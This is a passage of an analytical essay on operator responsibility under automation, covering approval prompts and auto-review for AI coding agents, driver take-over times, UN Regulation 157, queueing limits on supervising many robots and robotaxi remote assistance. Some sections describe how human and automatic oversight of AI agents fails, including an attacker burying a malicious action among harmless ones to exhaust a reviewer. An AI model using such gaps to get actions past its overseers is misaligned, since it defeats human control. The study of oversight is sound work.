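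A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one action. In the first nine rounds, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action crashed the drone, so that all participants experienced a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

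Participants with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, while those three groups did not differ significantly. Faas and colleagues used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares the groups by the rank order of their answers. Dividing its statistic *H* by the number of participants minus one gives the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups:

| Rating | *H* | Share between groups |
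|---|---|---|
| own responsibility for the crash | 98.87 | 36% |
| having caused the crash or been able to prevent it | 58.58 | 21% |
| having foreseen or understood it | 18.56 | 7% |
| the system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |

People without a choice felt less responsible, but their ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly from those of people who had a choice.

These findings concern how responsible participants felt, and people can feel responsible without meeting the control condition. In the final round, no participant could have prevented the crash, so by the preventability test those with six actions had no more control over it than those with one. Those with six felt more responsible because they reasonably believed that a better choice existed. A deployer could exploit this by giving operators several options that all fail, and the operators might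 then blame themselves.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove ineffective options as long as some meaningful choice remains, and they warn against offering "pseudo-choices". Their participants rarely rejected every action, probably because rejection could not resolve the situation. Counts by group show 22 rejections with one option and 6 to 11 in each of the others, out of 700 decisions per group. (These add up to 50, but the paper's discussion gives 44.)

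Participants made better decisions only when they had one option, and reducing the options from six to two did not significantly help. This suggests that safety and choice may be hard to combine. The improvement with one option is expected, since that option was always correct in the first nine rounds. Faas and colleagues therefore question whether the law should require a human overseer where the design undermines the overseer's responsibility and human involvement brings little benefit. The participants were not trained operators and nothing real was at stake, so professional operators might respond differently.

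### Approval prompts in AI agents

AI agents that write software and run commands have made confirmation an everyday task. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code, its coding agent, originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, which is level 5. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says this kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Users could also switch the prompts off. OpenAI's Codex has three main settings: it asks before running any command outside a trusted set, asks only when it needs to go beyond set limits on files and network access, or never asks. Under the middle setting, Codex is at about level 7 inside the limits and at level 5 when it asks to cross them.

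Both companies have since added automatic review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a third option between frequent human approval and full access. A separate agent approves or denies the requests that would otherwise go to the user. OpenAI reports that sessions then stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it reviews.

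Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The 97% doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Rejecting a plan may also be easier because it prompts Claude to revise it, while rejecting a command interrupts work the user has asked for.

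Anthropic's experiment provides stronger evidence. While 1,053 paid testers were working, a research vendor replaced one of their approval prompts with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Approving the prompt did not run the command, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual. Anthropic was also promoting the automatic reviewer, so it had an interest in the result. The developer Simon Willison agrees that automatic review is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

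Yan had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these extra actions. Another group first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the extra actions that the assistant asked about. Of the 148 extra actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

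Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since a user is entitled to extend a task. Most people, for example, let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan's comparison of approval rates is also not fully randomised, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it. Participants in every group, including the one that let the most extra actions through, still reported a high degree of control.

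A click on "approve" is weaker evidence of a considered decision than it looks. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. Only 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents did, so after an accident there may be no record of what a developer approved. How far habit and the number of requests excuse the person who clicks is a separate question.

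Experienced users move from confirming towards aborting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervise. But people often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive (17%), and neither reason necessarily involves stopping a harm. Users can also interrupt only after the agent has started, which may be too late to stop an action that finishes at once.

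Automatic review goes further, because a machine confirms actions and the user keeps mainly the power to abort. Users previously had to turn the prompts off themselves, with the command-line option "--dangerously-skip-permissions". In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so users who had never chosen a setting stopped getting the prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

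## How much time does an operator need to be able to prevent harm?

An operator who is authorized to veto or abort a machine's action can do so only if she acts in time. The time she has depends on the hazard and the machine, and the time she needs varies between people and occasions. Whether she meets the control condition is therefore partly a matter of probability.

### The window and the response

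The intervention window runs from the first sign of danger available to the operator to the last moment when acting can still prevent the harm. It is usually shorter than the time left before the accident. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h is heading for a stationary lorry. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², it needs about 48 metres to stop, which it would cover in 1.7 seconds without braking. If the first sign appears five seconds before impact, the driver has 3.3 seconds to start braking.

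Her response has five parts:

- noticing the sign;
- understanding what it means;
- choosing what to do;
- acting, for instance by moving a foot to the brake;
- the machine's own delay before the command takes effect.

An analysis can count the machine's delay as part of the response time or subtract it from the window, but not both. For Matthias's Mars technician, this delay alone made prevention impossible. An operator supervising several machines may also be busy with another one when the sign appears, which adds waiting time. Adding up the parts of the response is a simplification, since a driver may brake before she understands why.

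### Deadlines in strategic logic

Timed alternating-time temporal logic (TATL) adds clocks to ATL, so that a formula can include a deadline. In the notation of Jensen, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions*, slightly adapted,

⟨⟨operator⟩⟩(¬*crash* U≤3 *stopped*)

means that the operator has a strategy that always brings the machine to a stop within 3 time units, with no crash before then. (U stands for "until".) Jensen and colleagues give an example with three players and one clock, in which the second player can ensure that the system reaches its goal but cannot guarantee that it gets there in under 5 time units. Plain ATL would credit that player with the ability and miss the delay.

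In this logic, a player can act at the exact instant its strategy prescribes, so the modeller has to add human delays. The modeller might include a "noticing" state, which the operator leaves after 1 to 6 seconds. Whether she could have prevented a crash then depends on whether she or the environment controls when she leaves. If she does, she can always leave after 1 second, even though real operators are sometimes slower. If the environment does, it can keep her there for 6 seconds. With a 3-second window and no other delays, she could have prevented the crash in the first model but not in the second.

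*Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic*, by Arias, Jamroga and colleagues (2023), describes a more expressive logic that can also restrict agents to uniform strategies. Its formulas distinguish a strategy that succeeds in every possible course of events from one that succeeds in at least one. If the environment controls the delay, the operator has a strategy that succeeds in at least one course of events, but none that succeeds in all of them. This describes her position accurately but doesn't measure how often she would be in time.

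### Ability as a probability

We can instead define her ability as

P(noticing + understanding + choosing + acting + machine delay ≤ window).

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the total response time has a log-normal distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This suits response times, which cannot be negative and are occasionally very long. The probability of responding within *w* seconds is

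Φ((ln *w* − ln 2.5) / 0.5),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

| Window | Probability of responding in time |
|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 15% |
| 2 seconds | 33% |
| 3 seconds | 64% |
| 5 seconds | 92% |
| 10 seconds | 99.7% |

A slower radio link that uses up one second of a three-second window cuts the operator's chance from 64% to 33%. Losing a second from a ten-second window makes almost no difference.

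The average response time is a poor guide to how much time operators need. Here the mean is 2.8 seconds, and an operator given exactly that long would respond too late about 40% of the time. The model also assumes that everyone responds eventually. If operators are asleep on 2% of occasions, they can't respond in time on more than 98% of occasions, however long the window is.

### Which probability counts as "able"?

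How much time an operator needs depends on why the question is being asked. A designer has to consider how often the hazard will arise, because even an operator who acts in time in 99.7% of emergencies would be late about three times in 1,000.

After an accident, a court may ask whether a proper response would more likely than not have prevented the harm. By that standard, an operator with a three-second window could have prevented it, but one with 1.5 seconds could not. This establishes a causal link, but it doesn't show that the operator with three seconds was careless. Suppose one operator in ten isn't watching and never responds in time, while the others respond as in the table. If an operator with a three-second window doesn't respond in time, the chance that she wasn't watching is only about 24%. With a ten-second window, it is about 98%. A late response is therefore good evidence of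 carelessness only if nearly every attentive person would have responded in time. This is a reason to set the threshold for blame high, perhaps at 95% or more, unless a camera or log shows what she was doing.

A high threshold doesn't excuse an operator from trying. If she sees the danger and has a 15% chance of stopping the machine, she ought to press the button. We can criticise her if she doesn't, but that is different from blaming her for the crash.

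A 64% chance can mean either that each operator succeeds on 64% of occasions or that 64% of operators always succeed and the rest never do. In the second case, a deployer could test whether a particular operator has the ability before assigning her the job.

### What take-over studies measure

Much of the evidence comes from automated driving, where researchers measure *take-over time*, which is how long a driver takes to resume control after the automation asks her to or fails. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Mean take-over times were shorter when:

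- the situation was more urgent;
- drivers were not using a handheld device or doing another visual task;
- drivers had already experienced a take-over in the same experiment;
- the request came as a sound or vibration, and not only as a visual signal or not at all.

Age had no consistent effect.

The driver controls some of these factors, such as whether she holds a phone, and the manufacturer controls others, such as whether the take-over request makes a sound. The effect of earlier take-overs suggests that some experiments overestimate how well drivers respond, because a participant who has just had one emergency is better prepared for another than someone on an ordinary commute.

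Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and the standard deviation of take-over times were highly correlated, so conditions that lengthen the average take-over time also make the times more variable. The log-normal model has this property if the log standard deviation stays fixed. In the illustration, if a distraction raised the median from 2.5 to 3.5 seconds, the slowest 5% of responses would take at least 8 seconds instead of 5.7. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that the analysis used mean times, so some individuals may have taken much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution, which averages describe poorly.

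Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers who have more time available generally take longer to resume control and perform better when they do, a result highlighted in a more recent systematic review led by Liang, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025). This is a problem for the calculation above, which treats response time as independent of the time available. A driver with ten seconds may take six because she has no need to hurry, and an analyst who assumed she needed all six would underestimate her ability in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. The control condition concerns that ability, which the response times recorded in experiments don't measure directly.

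### Hands on the wheel

A driver can hold the wheel before she understands the traffic around her. Martens and Zhang point out that the meta-analysis covered take-over time but not take-over quality, meaning how well drivers drove once they were back in control.

Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, describe a simulator study in which they and colleagues made the automation fail without warning. On one drive, participants monitored the road and read words on overhead signs. On the other, they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear shift. With the extra task, they took longer to resume control and left their lane more often. Their eye movements were also more erratic after the failure, which Merat and Louw attribute to a search for useful information on the road and dashboard.

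Professionals have this problem too. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot took control but sometimes over-corrected, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic.

Suppose, in another invented example, that the time drivers take to understand the situation has a median of 7 seconds and the same log standard deviation as before. After ten seconds, 99.7% of drivers have their hands on the wheel, but only 76% know what is going on. After three seconds, the figures are 64% and 5%. Having hands on the wheel may be enough if the right response is to brake, but changing lanes in traffic requires understanding the situation. An analyst who uses the distribution of hands-on-wheel times for a hazard that requires understanding will hold many drivers responsible for decisions they were not yet able to make.

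### A request that nobody answers

The engineering society SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, the driver must supervise constantly. At level 3, called conditional driving automation, the car does all the driving within certain limits. The driver may do something else but must take over when the car signals.

Inagaki and Sheridan, whose case for automatic braking appeared above, argue that level 3 as SAE defined it in 2016 is not a sensible target because of what happens when the driver doesn't respond. In the basic design, the system prompts the driver to take over within *T* seconds and then switches off, whether or not she has. If she has fallen asleep or cannot make sense of the situation, nobody is driving.

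They compare this with three other designs, using the ten-level scale of automation to describe the request:

- The car waits for confirmation that the driver has taken over and otherwise tries to reach a safe state, as the HAVEit cars did by stopping.
- The driver may refuse the request, and the car then tries to reach a safe state. If she gives no answer, it switches off.
- The car tells her to take over at once and switches off shortly afterwards.

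Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over within *T* seconds, *a* the benefit when she does, *b* the benefit when the car handles the situation itself, and *c* the cost when nobody is driving. The expected value is then

- *ap* − *c*(1 − *p*) for the basic design;
- *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*) for the car that waits for confirmation.

The second design is better by (*b* + *c*)(1 − *p*), which is positive whenever some drivers fail to respond. The design with a right of refusal falls between these two, because it rescues only the drivers who say they can't cope. The design that switches off almost at once is worst, because fewer drivers respond in time and those who do may drive badly.

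This method ranks the designs for a given *T* but doesn't determine how long *T* should be, which the window calculation can do. With the illustrative response times, 1 − *p* is 36% if *T* is three seconds and 0.3% if it is ten. A longer *T* makes the basic design safer, but the car that waits for confirmation remains better unless every driver always responds.

Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a car that brakes gently as it issues the request, which alerts the driver and gives her more time. This helps in the basic design, but in the design that waits for confirmation it helps only if the driver handles emergencies better than the car (*a* > *b*). If she handles them worse, prompting her to take over makes the outcome worse.

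The ranking assumes that drivers respond equally often in all the designs except the last. But a driver who knows that the car will act if she doesn't has less reason to respond, so she may respond less often. The ranking would change only if many more drivers ignored the request and the car's own manoeuvre were much worse than a human take-over. A more serious problem is that the fault that caused the request may also prevent the car from driving on, in which case *b* is no better than −*c*.

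Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish their design from level 4, where the car needs no human fallback and the driver need not respond to requests at all. Their car also always gets itself to safety, but the driver is still expected to respond. They conclude that SAE should add a level or rewrite the definition of level 3.

### The ten seconds in Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets rules for cars that keep their lane automatically at up to 130 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation first came into force in January 2021, and a treaty record (United Nations, 2020) lists 57 parties.

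When such a car reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand", which works as follows:

1. The car shows a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and keeps driving.
2. After at most 4 seconds the warning becomes more insistent and, if the car is moving, includes a vibration or similar physical cue.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings it to a standstill. It must not begin this earlier than 10 seconds after the demand started, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

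For events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At a steady 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s², the most it should normally aim for in this manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres, so it must issue the demand more than half a kilometre ahead unless it slows down in the meantime. For unplanned events, such as a load falling from a truck, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event.

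The ten seconds are close to the minimum that Porter and colleagues consider feasible for a safe take-over. The car also isn't left uncontrolled when they run out, so the regulation largely adopts the remedy that Inagaki and Sheridan recommend. The exception is a severe failure, when the car may begin stopping immediately and the regulation allows for it no longer being able to meet all the requirements.

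The regulation also requires some evidence of attention, beyond hands on the wheel. If the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a demand to take over, automated driving may switch off only after the car checks that she is attentive. She counts as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road, is looking at a mirror, or has her head turned towards the driving task. Before any demand, the car must monitor whether she is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or deliberate movement in the last 30 seconds. These checks would detect a sleeping driver, but they can't show that a driver who is looking at the road understands the situation.

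In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In response, the international motoring federation FIA said in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving, and that regulators should not underestimate the demands on users expected to supervise.

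### Control handed over just before impact

Now suppose that the car heading for the lorry at 100 km/h has no such safeguards, and simply switches off and sounds an alarm. If the driver had no earlier sign of danger and can only brake, the illustrative response times give:

| Hand-over before impact | Time left to start braking | Probability of avoiding the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | none | 0% |
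| 3 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 9% |
| 5 seconds | 3.3 seconds | 70% |
| 10 seconds | 8.3 seconds | 99% |

In the first row, the driver has full authority over the car when it hits the lorry, so a log that records only who was in control at that moment will list her. But even an instant response would have come too late. Because TATL formulas can be nested, they can express that the car can ensure that, whenever the driver is in control, she has no strategy for avoiding the crash. Under Flemisch's rule, she should then have no responsibility for the crash, unless she ignored earlier requests.

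Regulation 157 requires the car to brake or swerve itself if a collision is imminent, and it lets the system delay switching off until the danger has passed. The car must also have a data recorder that logs how the system and the driver interacted.

The verdict on the driver is harsher if she was supposed to be supervising, as at level 2. Her time to act then starts at the first sign of danger available to her, which may come well before the alarm. If she could see the lorry from 300 metres away, she had nearly eleven seconds before impact, and a late alarm doesn't excuse her for not watching. The same question of when the first sign was available arises for the human supervisor in Uber's fatal test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

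But a driver can see a lorry without knowing that the car won't brake for it. Suppose the car normally starts braking four seconds before it would hit an obstacle. Until then, even an attentive driver has no sign that anything is wrong, and after that she has only 2.3 seconds to start braking, which she manages 42% of the time. She could do better by braking for every lorry before the car does, but then she would be doing the car's job, like the drone operator who always presses stop.

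*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites interviews with 26 professional safety drivers who coped with unpredictable automation by steering, braking or taking over early, often relying on tips from colleagues. Ordinary drivers get little training of this kind, but Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the law encourages people to blame these drivers for crashes they could do little to prevent.

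## How many systems can one operator supervise and still be responsible for each?

An operator supervising several machines may be busy with one when another gets into trouble, and she can lose her chance to prevent a harm before she learns of the problem. Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can handle. Queueing theory gives a lower number, and the difference matters for deciding which harms she could have prevented.

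### Neglect time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the observation that a robot usually performs worse the longer its user ignores it. Its *neglect time* (NT) is how long it takes to fall below an acceptable minimum. Its *interaction time* (IT) is how long the user then needs to get it going again. A robot that runs for 4 minutes unattended and then needs 1 minute of help takes up one minute in every five, or 20% of her time, so she can keep five of them running. In general,

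fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1,

where *fan-out* is the number of systems one person can supervise effectively at the same time.

Five robots fit into her time only if they ask for help in strict rotation. In practice two will sometimes need her at once, so Cummings and co-authors added *waiting time* (WT), which a robot spends needing help before it gets any:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

One minute of waiting cuts the number of robots one operator can supervise from five to three. Each robot is now out of action for two minutes in every six, so with three robots, an average of one is out of action at any moment. Because the operator isn't necessarily working throughout a robot's wait, the second formula measures how much poor performance the deployer will tolerate more than how hard the operator can work.

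Both formulas treat the times as fixed, but interaction time grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, working out its situation, planning what it should do, and instructing it. The first two get harder as robots are added, and they think working out each robot's situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. If interaction time in the example rises from 1 minute to 1.5, fan-out falls from 5 to 3.7 even if no robot has to wait.

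Neglect time also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich's simple example measures progress towards a target, and the robot stops when it meets a rock. An analyst of responsibility needs to set the minimum by safety instead. A robot stopped in an empty field can wait an hour without hurting anyone, but one reversing towards a pedestrian has a neglect time of a second or two.

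### Experiments on operator capacity

According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), participants in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* study assigned goals to simulated robots in a search task, and the benefit of extra robots tailed off after about eight. Olsen and Wood suspected that this plateau depends heavily on the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work that put the number at eight to twelve.

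Harder tasks give much lower figures. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. These are estimates of how many robots a person could manage, calculated from the share of time people spent interacting with the robot (about 43% and 60%).

*FleetScape* (2026) used fan-out to choose the number of drones for an inspection study. In pilot tests, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions were quick take-offs. The rest were manual takeovers after a collision warning or loss of GPS, which took about 38 seconds, and route replanning, which took about 51 seconds. These times imply a fan-out between 9 and 14. But if a collision warning arrives just as the pilot starts replanning another drone's route, she could take 51 seconds to respond, unless she notices the warning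 and breaks off. Fan-out is calculated from average times, so it does not account for this delay.

A plateau in productivity is also a poor guide to safety, because an operator may start missing dangers well before another robot stops adding to the targets found. Evidence on the strain of supervising more robots is more mixed. In *From One to Many* (2024), people interacting with a robot swarm rated the task as harder and themselves as more aroused when more robots were active, but these ratings don't measure performance. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which oversight got worse when one person monitored several vehicles, robots or agents under time pressure or in cluttered conditions. The time available to intervene was consistently among the best predictors of how well people took over,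 and often mattered more than their experience.

Researchers can also measure *utilisation*, the share of an operator's time that her systems take up. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed how long a person spent rescuing one robot as it learned a task, then multiplied by ten to estimate that ten robots would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. If calls for help arrive at random, an operator at the top of that range will already be busy when 30.8% of them come in. The paper warns that its averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

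### The single-server queue

To find out how long calls wait, suppose that an operator supervises ten systems. Each needs help once every 20 minutes on average, and each call takes her one minute on average. She therefore gets a call about every two minutes and is busy half the time. By the first formula her fan-out is 20, so ten systems look like a light load.

The standard model of a single-server queue assumes that calls arrive at random, that their lengths vary widely around the average, and that she answers them in order. If ρ is her utilisation and calls average one minute, the share that wait longer than *t* minutes is

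ρ × e^(−(1 − ρ)*t*).

With ρ = 0.5 and *t* = 1, this is 0.5 × 0.607, or about 30%. The same formula gives the other rows below.

| Systems | Operator busy | Average wait | Calls that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 20 seconds | 12% |
| 10 | 50% | 1 minute | 30% |
| 15 | 75% | 3 minutes | 58% |
| 18 | 90% | 9 minutes | 81% |
| 20 | 100% | grows without limit | nearly all, in the end |

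At a fan-out of 20, the operator never catches up. Including waiting time in the formula gives a better estimate. With a one-minute wait, the result is 19/2 + 1 = 10.5 systems, close to the ten that produce a wait of that length.

The 30% figure depends on the assumptions. If every call took exactly one minute, about 18% would wait longer than a minute. If a system that is already waiting can't call again, which is realistic for a robot that has stopped, the figure is about 22%. But waits are longer when calls come in bunches, which happens when they share a cause such as bad weather.

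### Responsible for each, but not for all

Suppose some of these calls are emergencies, in which harm follows unless the operator starts to act within a minute. In about 30% of them, the minute will pass before she is free to start. For emergencies that allow only a few seconds, the share is close to half, because she is on another call half the time. Her own response time raises both shares.

When two systems alert the operator at the same moment and each must be handled within one minute, she can save either one but has no strategy that saves both. An investigator who looks at either accident alone will find that she could have prevented it.

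She could also have dropped a routine call to take an emergency. But if an emergency looks like any other request until she opens it, no uniform strategy lets her switch only for emergencies. She would have to abandon every call as soon as the next one arrived, which would leave many systems without help. Suppose instead that the machines can flag emergencies reliably and the operator may interrupt routine calls for them. If one call in 100 is an emergency, only about 0.2% of emergencies would wait over a minute. Olsen and Goodrich warn that automatic flags can mislead, giving the example of a security system that shows the guard the camera with the most movement and, in a windstorm, keeps showing trees waving in the car park.

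So an operator can be responsible for each of ten systems only in a qualified sense. She answers for taking calls promptly, for handling them competently, and for the emergencies that reach her in time. The deployer answers for the 30% that reach her too late, because it chose to give her ten systems. With ten systems instead of five, about five times as many emergencies reach her too late, because there are more emergencies and the waits are longer.

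An operator's responsibility for a particular accident depends more on what the log shows she was doing when the system called for help than on her average workload. If she was idle, having nine other systems to supervise does not excuse her. If she was properly occupied with another emergency, she fails the control condition for responsibility, even if her employer's records assign the system to her.

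### Robotaxis and their remote assistants

The largest deployments of this kind are robotaxi fleets. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. That fleet includes parked cars, so fewer than 43 vehicles per assistant were on the road at any moment. By June the fleet had grown to 3,500, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026).

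Other published ratios are hard to compare with this one. In *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, Wong cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of six vehicles per remote operations employee now and 26 by 2035. If the estimate counts all employees and not just those on duty, shift work explains part of its difference from the ratio above, since staffing one desk around the clock takes at least four people. A commentary on Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* says Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since relaxed the rule.

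These ratios don't measure how busy the assistants are. If a call took a minute, Waymo's assistants would be busy half the time if each car called every 86 minutes, and overwhelmed if each called every 43. Waymo says that calls typically last only seconds, so its assistants would be much less busy at those rates. But Waymo treats the frequency of calls as confidential, and *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that the six other companies the senator asked did too.

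Robotaxi companies also pool their assistants instead of giving each her own set of cars. At Waymo, a car's request goes to any available assistant trained for it. Pooling shortens queues. If ten operators shared 100 of the systems described above, each would still be busy half the time, but only about 4% of calls would wait at all, and about one in 4,000 would wait over a minute.

Pooling assistants changes what each one can be responsible for. Waymo says that its assistants don't monitor vehicles or look for moments to intervene, so they are not operators in the sense of supervisory control. If a car heads into danger without asking for help, no assistant has an intervention window. An assistant is responsible for the answers she gives, which can do harm. A federal investigation cited in the Markey report found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after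 relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

In its letter to Markey, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that it requires a truck to stay safe if its request gets no response, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Zoox wrote to him that it monitors how busy its assistants are during a shift and, if needed, will put fewer robotaxis into service or bring in more assistants. Waymo wrote that it measures assistants by correctness and handling time. Speed matters because if the lone operator in the earlier example took 90 seconds per call instead of 60, the share of calls waiting over a minute would rise from 30% to 63%. But measuring handling time also puts pressure on an assistant who needs longer to be sure.

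### When every car calls at once

Queue calculations like these assume that cars need help independently of one another. That assumption failed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed, and Waymo eventually paused the service.

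San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and vehicles blocked firefighters responding to two fires. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline for first responders. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so an assistant might have to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the system presents each car as a separate request.

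Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted in Fortune (2025), thought the cars' software had not failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems right, and it means the company was responsible. No assistant could have cleared the backlog by working harder. Waymo decided how many assistants to have on duty and when a car should ask for confirmation. It admits that it set its confirmation rules early in its deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale. Cummings argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode shows why companies' use of remote assistance should be regulated.

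The outcome was better during a hailstorm in Beijing three months earlier. Wong describes an assistant at the Chinese company Pony.ai who was extremely busy for several hours, checking cars and calling passengers. The cars had already pulled over by themselves, so the queue affected how long passengers waited for reassurance but not their safety.

### Oversight that tires the overseer

In the queue model, the operator performs as well on her hundredth call as on her first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption for people who approve the actions of AI coding agents. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score. It lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a reviewer, who must approve them before they run. Sending the reviewer more actions catches more of the dangerous ones that the guard would have let run, but it also tires the reviewer.

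In the model, a reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first *C* reviews. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. Turan ran this on 125 actions chosen to be difficult, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking:

| Reviews before tiring (*C*) | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through | If every action is sent |
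|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending everything for approval is less safe than sending about two-thirds. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With *C* at 25 and a guard that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeds 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. If the guard sends only 26% of routine actions, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless ones.

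If this is right, a deployer that sends every action for approval can't claim to have been as careful as possible, and a reviewer who misses the hundredth request has an excuse that the deployer created. But the support for the model is weak. Turan says that the result follows from the assumed decline in reliability, which no one has fitted to real reviewers. Tiredness is well documented, and Turan cites work on security analysts who receive too many alerts. The low refusal rate in Anthropic's test of approval prompts shows that people can review badly, but doesn't by itself show that they get worse with each prompt.

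The model also assumes that fatigue from reviews accumulates and never wears off, so 50 requests in an hour tire the reviewer as much as 50 in a month. The result also depends on the guard being able to tell risky actions from safe ones at least some of the time. If it chose at random, sending the reviewer more actions would always catch more dangerous ones, since even an exhausted reviewer in the model catches one in five.

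The percentages can't be assumed to hold in real work. Two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, close to the share that the model recommends sending for review, whereas most of what a coding agent does in an ordinary session is harmless. One person labelled the actions, and when Turan had a language model label them in the role of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately. Turan proposes a study to measure how real reviewers tire. Without one, the model gives a deployer a reason to limit requests to its reviewers, but the deployer can't use it to work out how many requests are too many.

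## What must an operator know about the situation to be responsible?

An operator may respond to a robot's call for help in time but give the wrong command because she misreads the situation. She meets the control condition because the right command would have worked, so her responsibility depends on whether she meets the epistemic condition.

### Three levels of awareness

Researchers call this kind of knowledge *situation awareness*. In the standard account, *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Endsley names limited attention and working memory as the main obstacles to it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) applies the same levels to people who work with AI.

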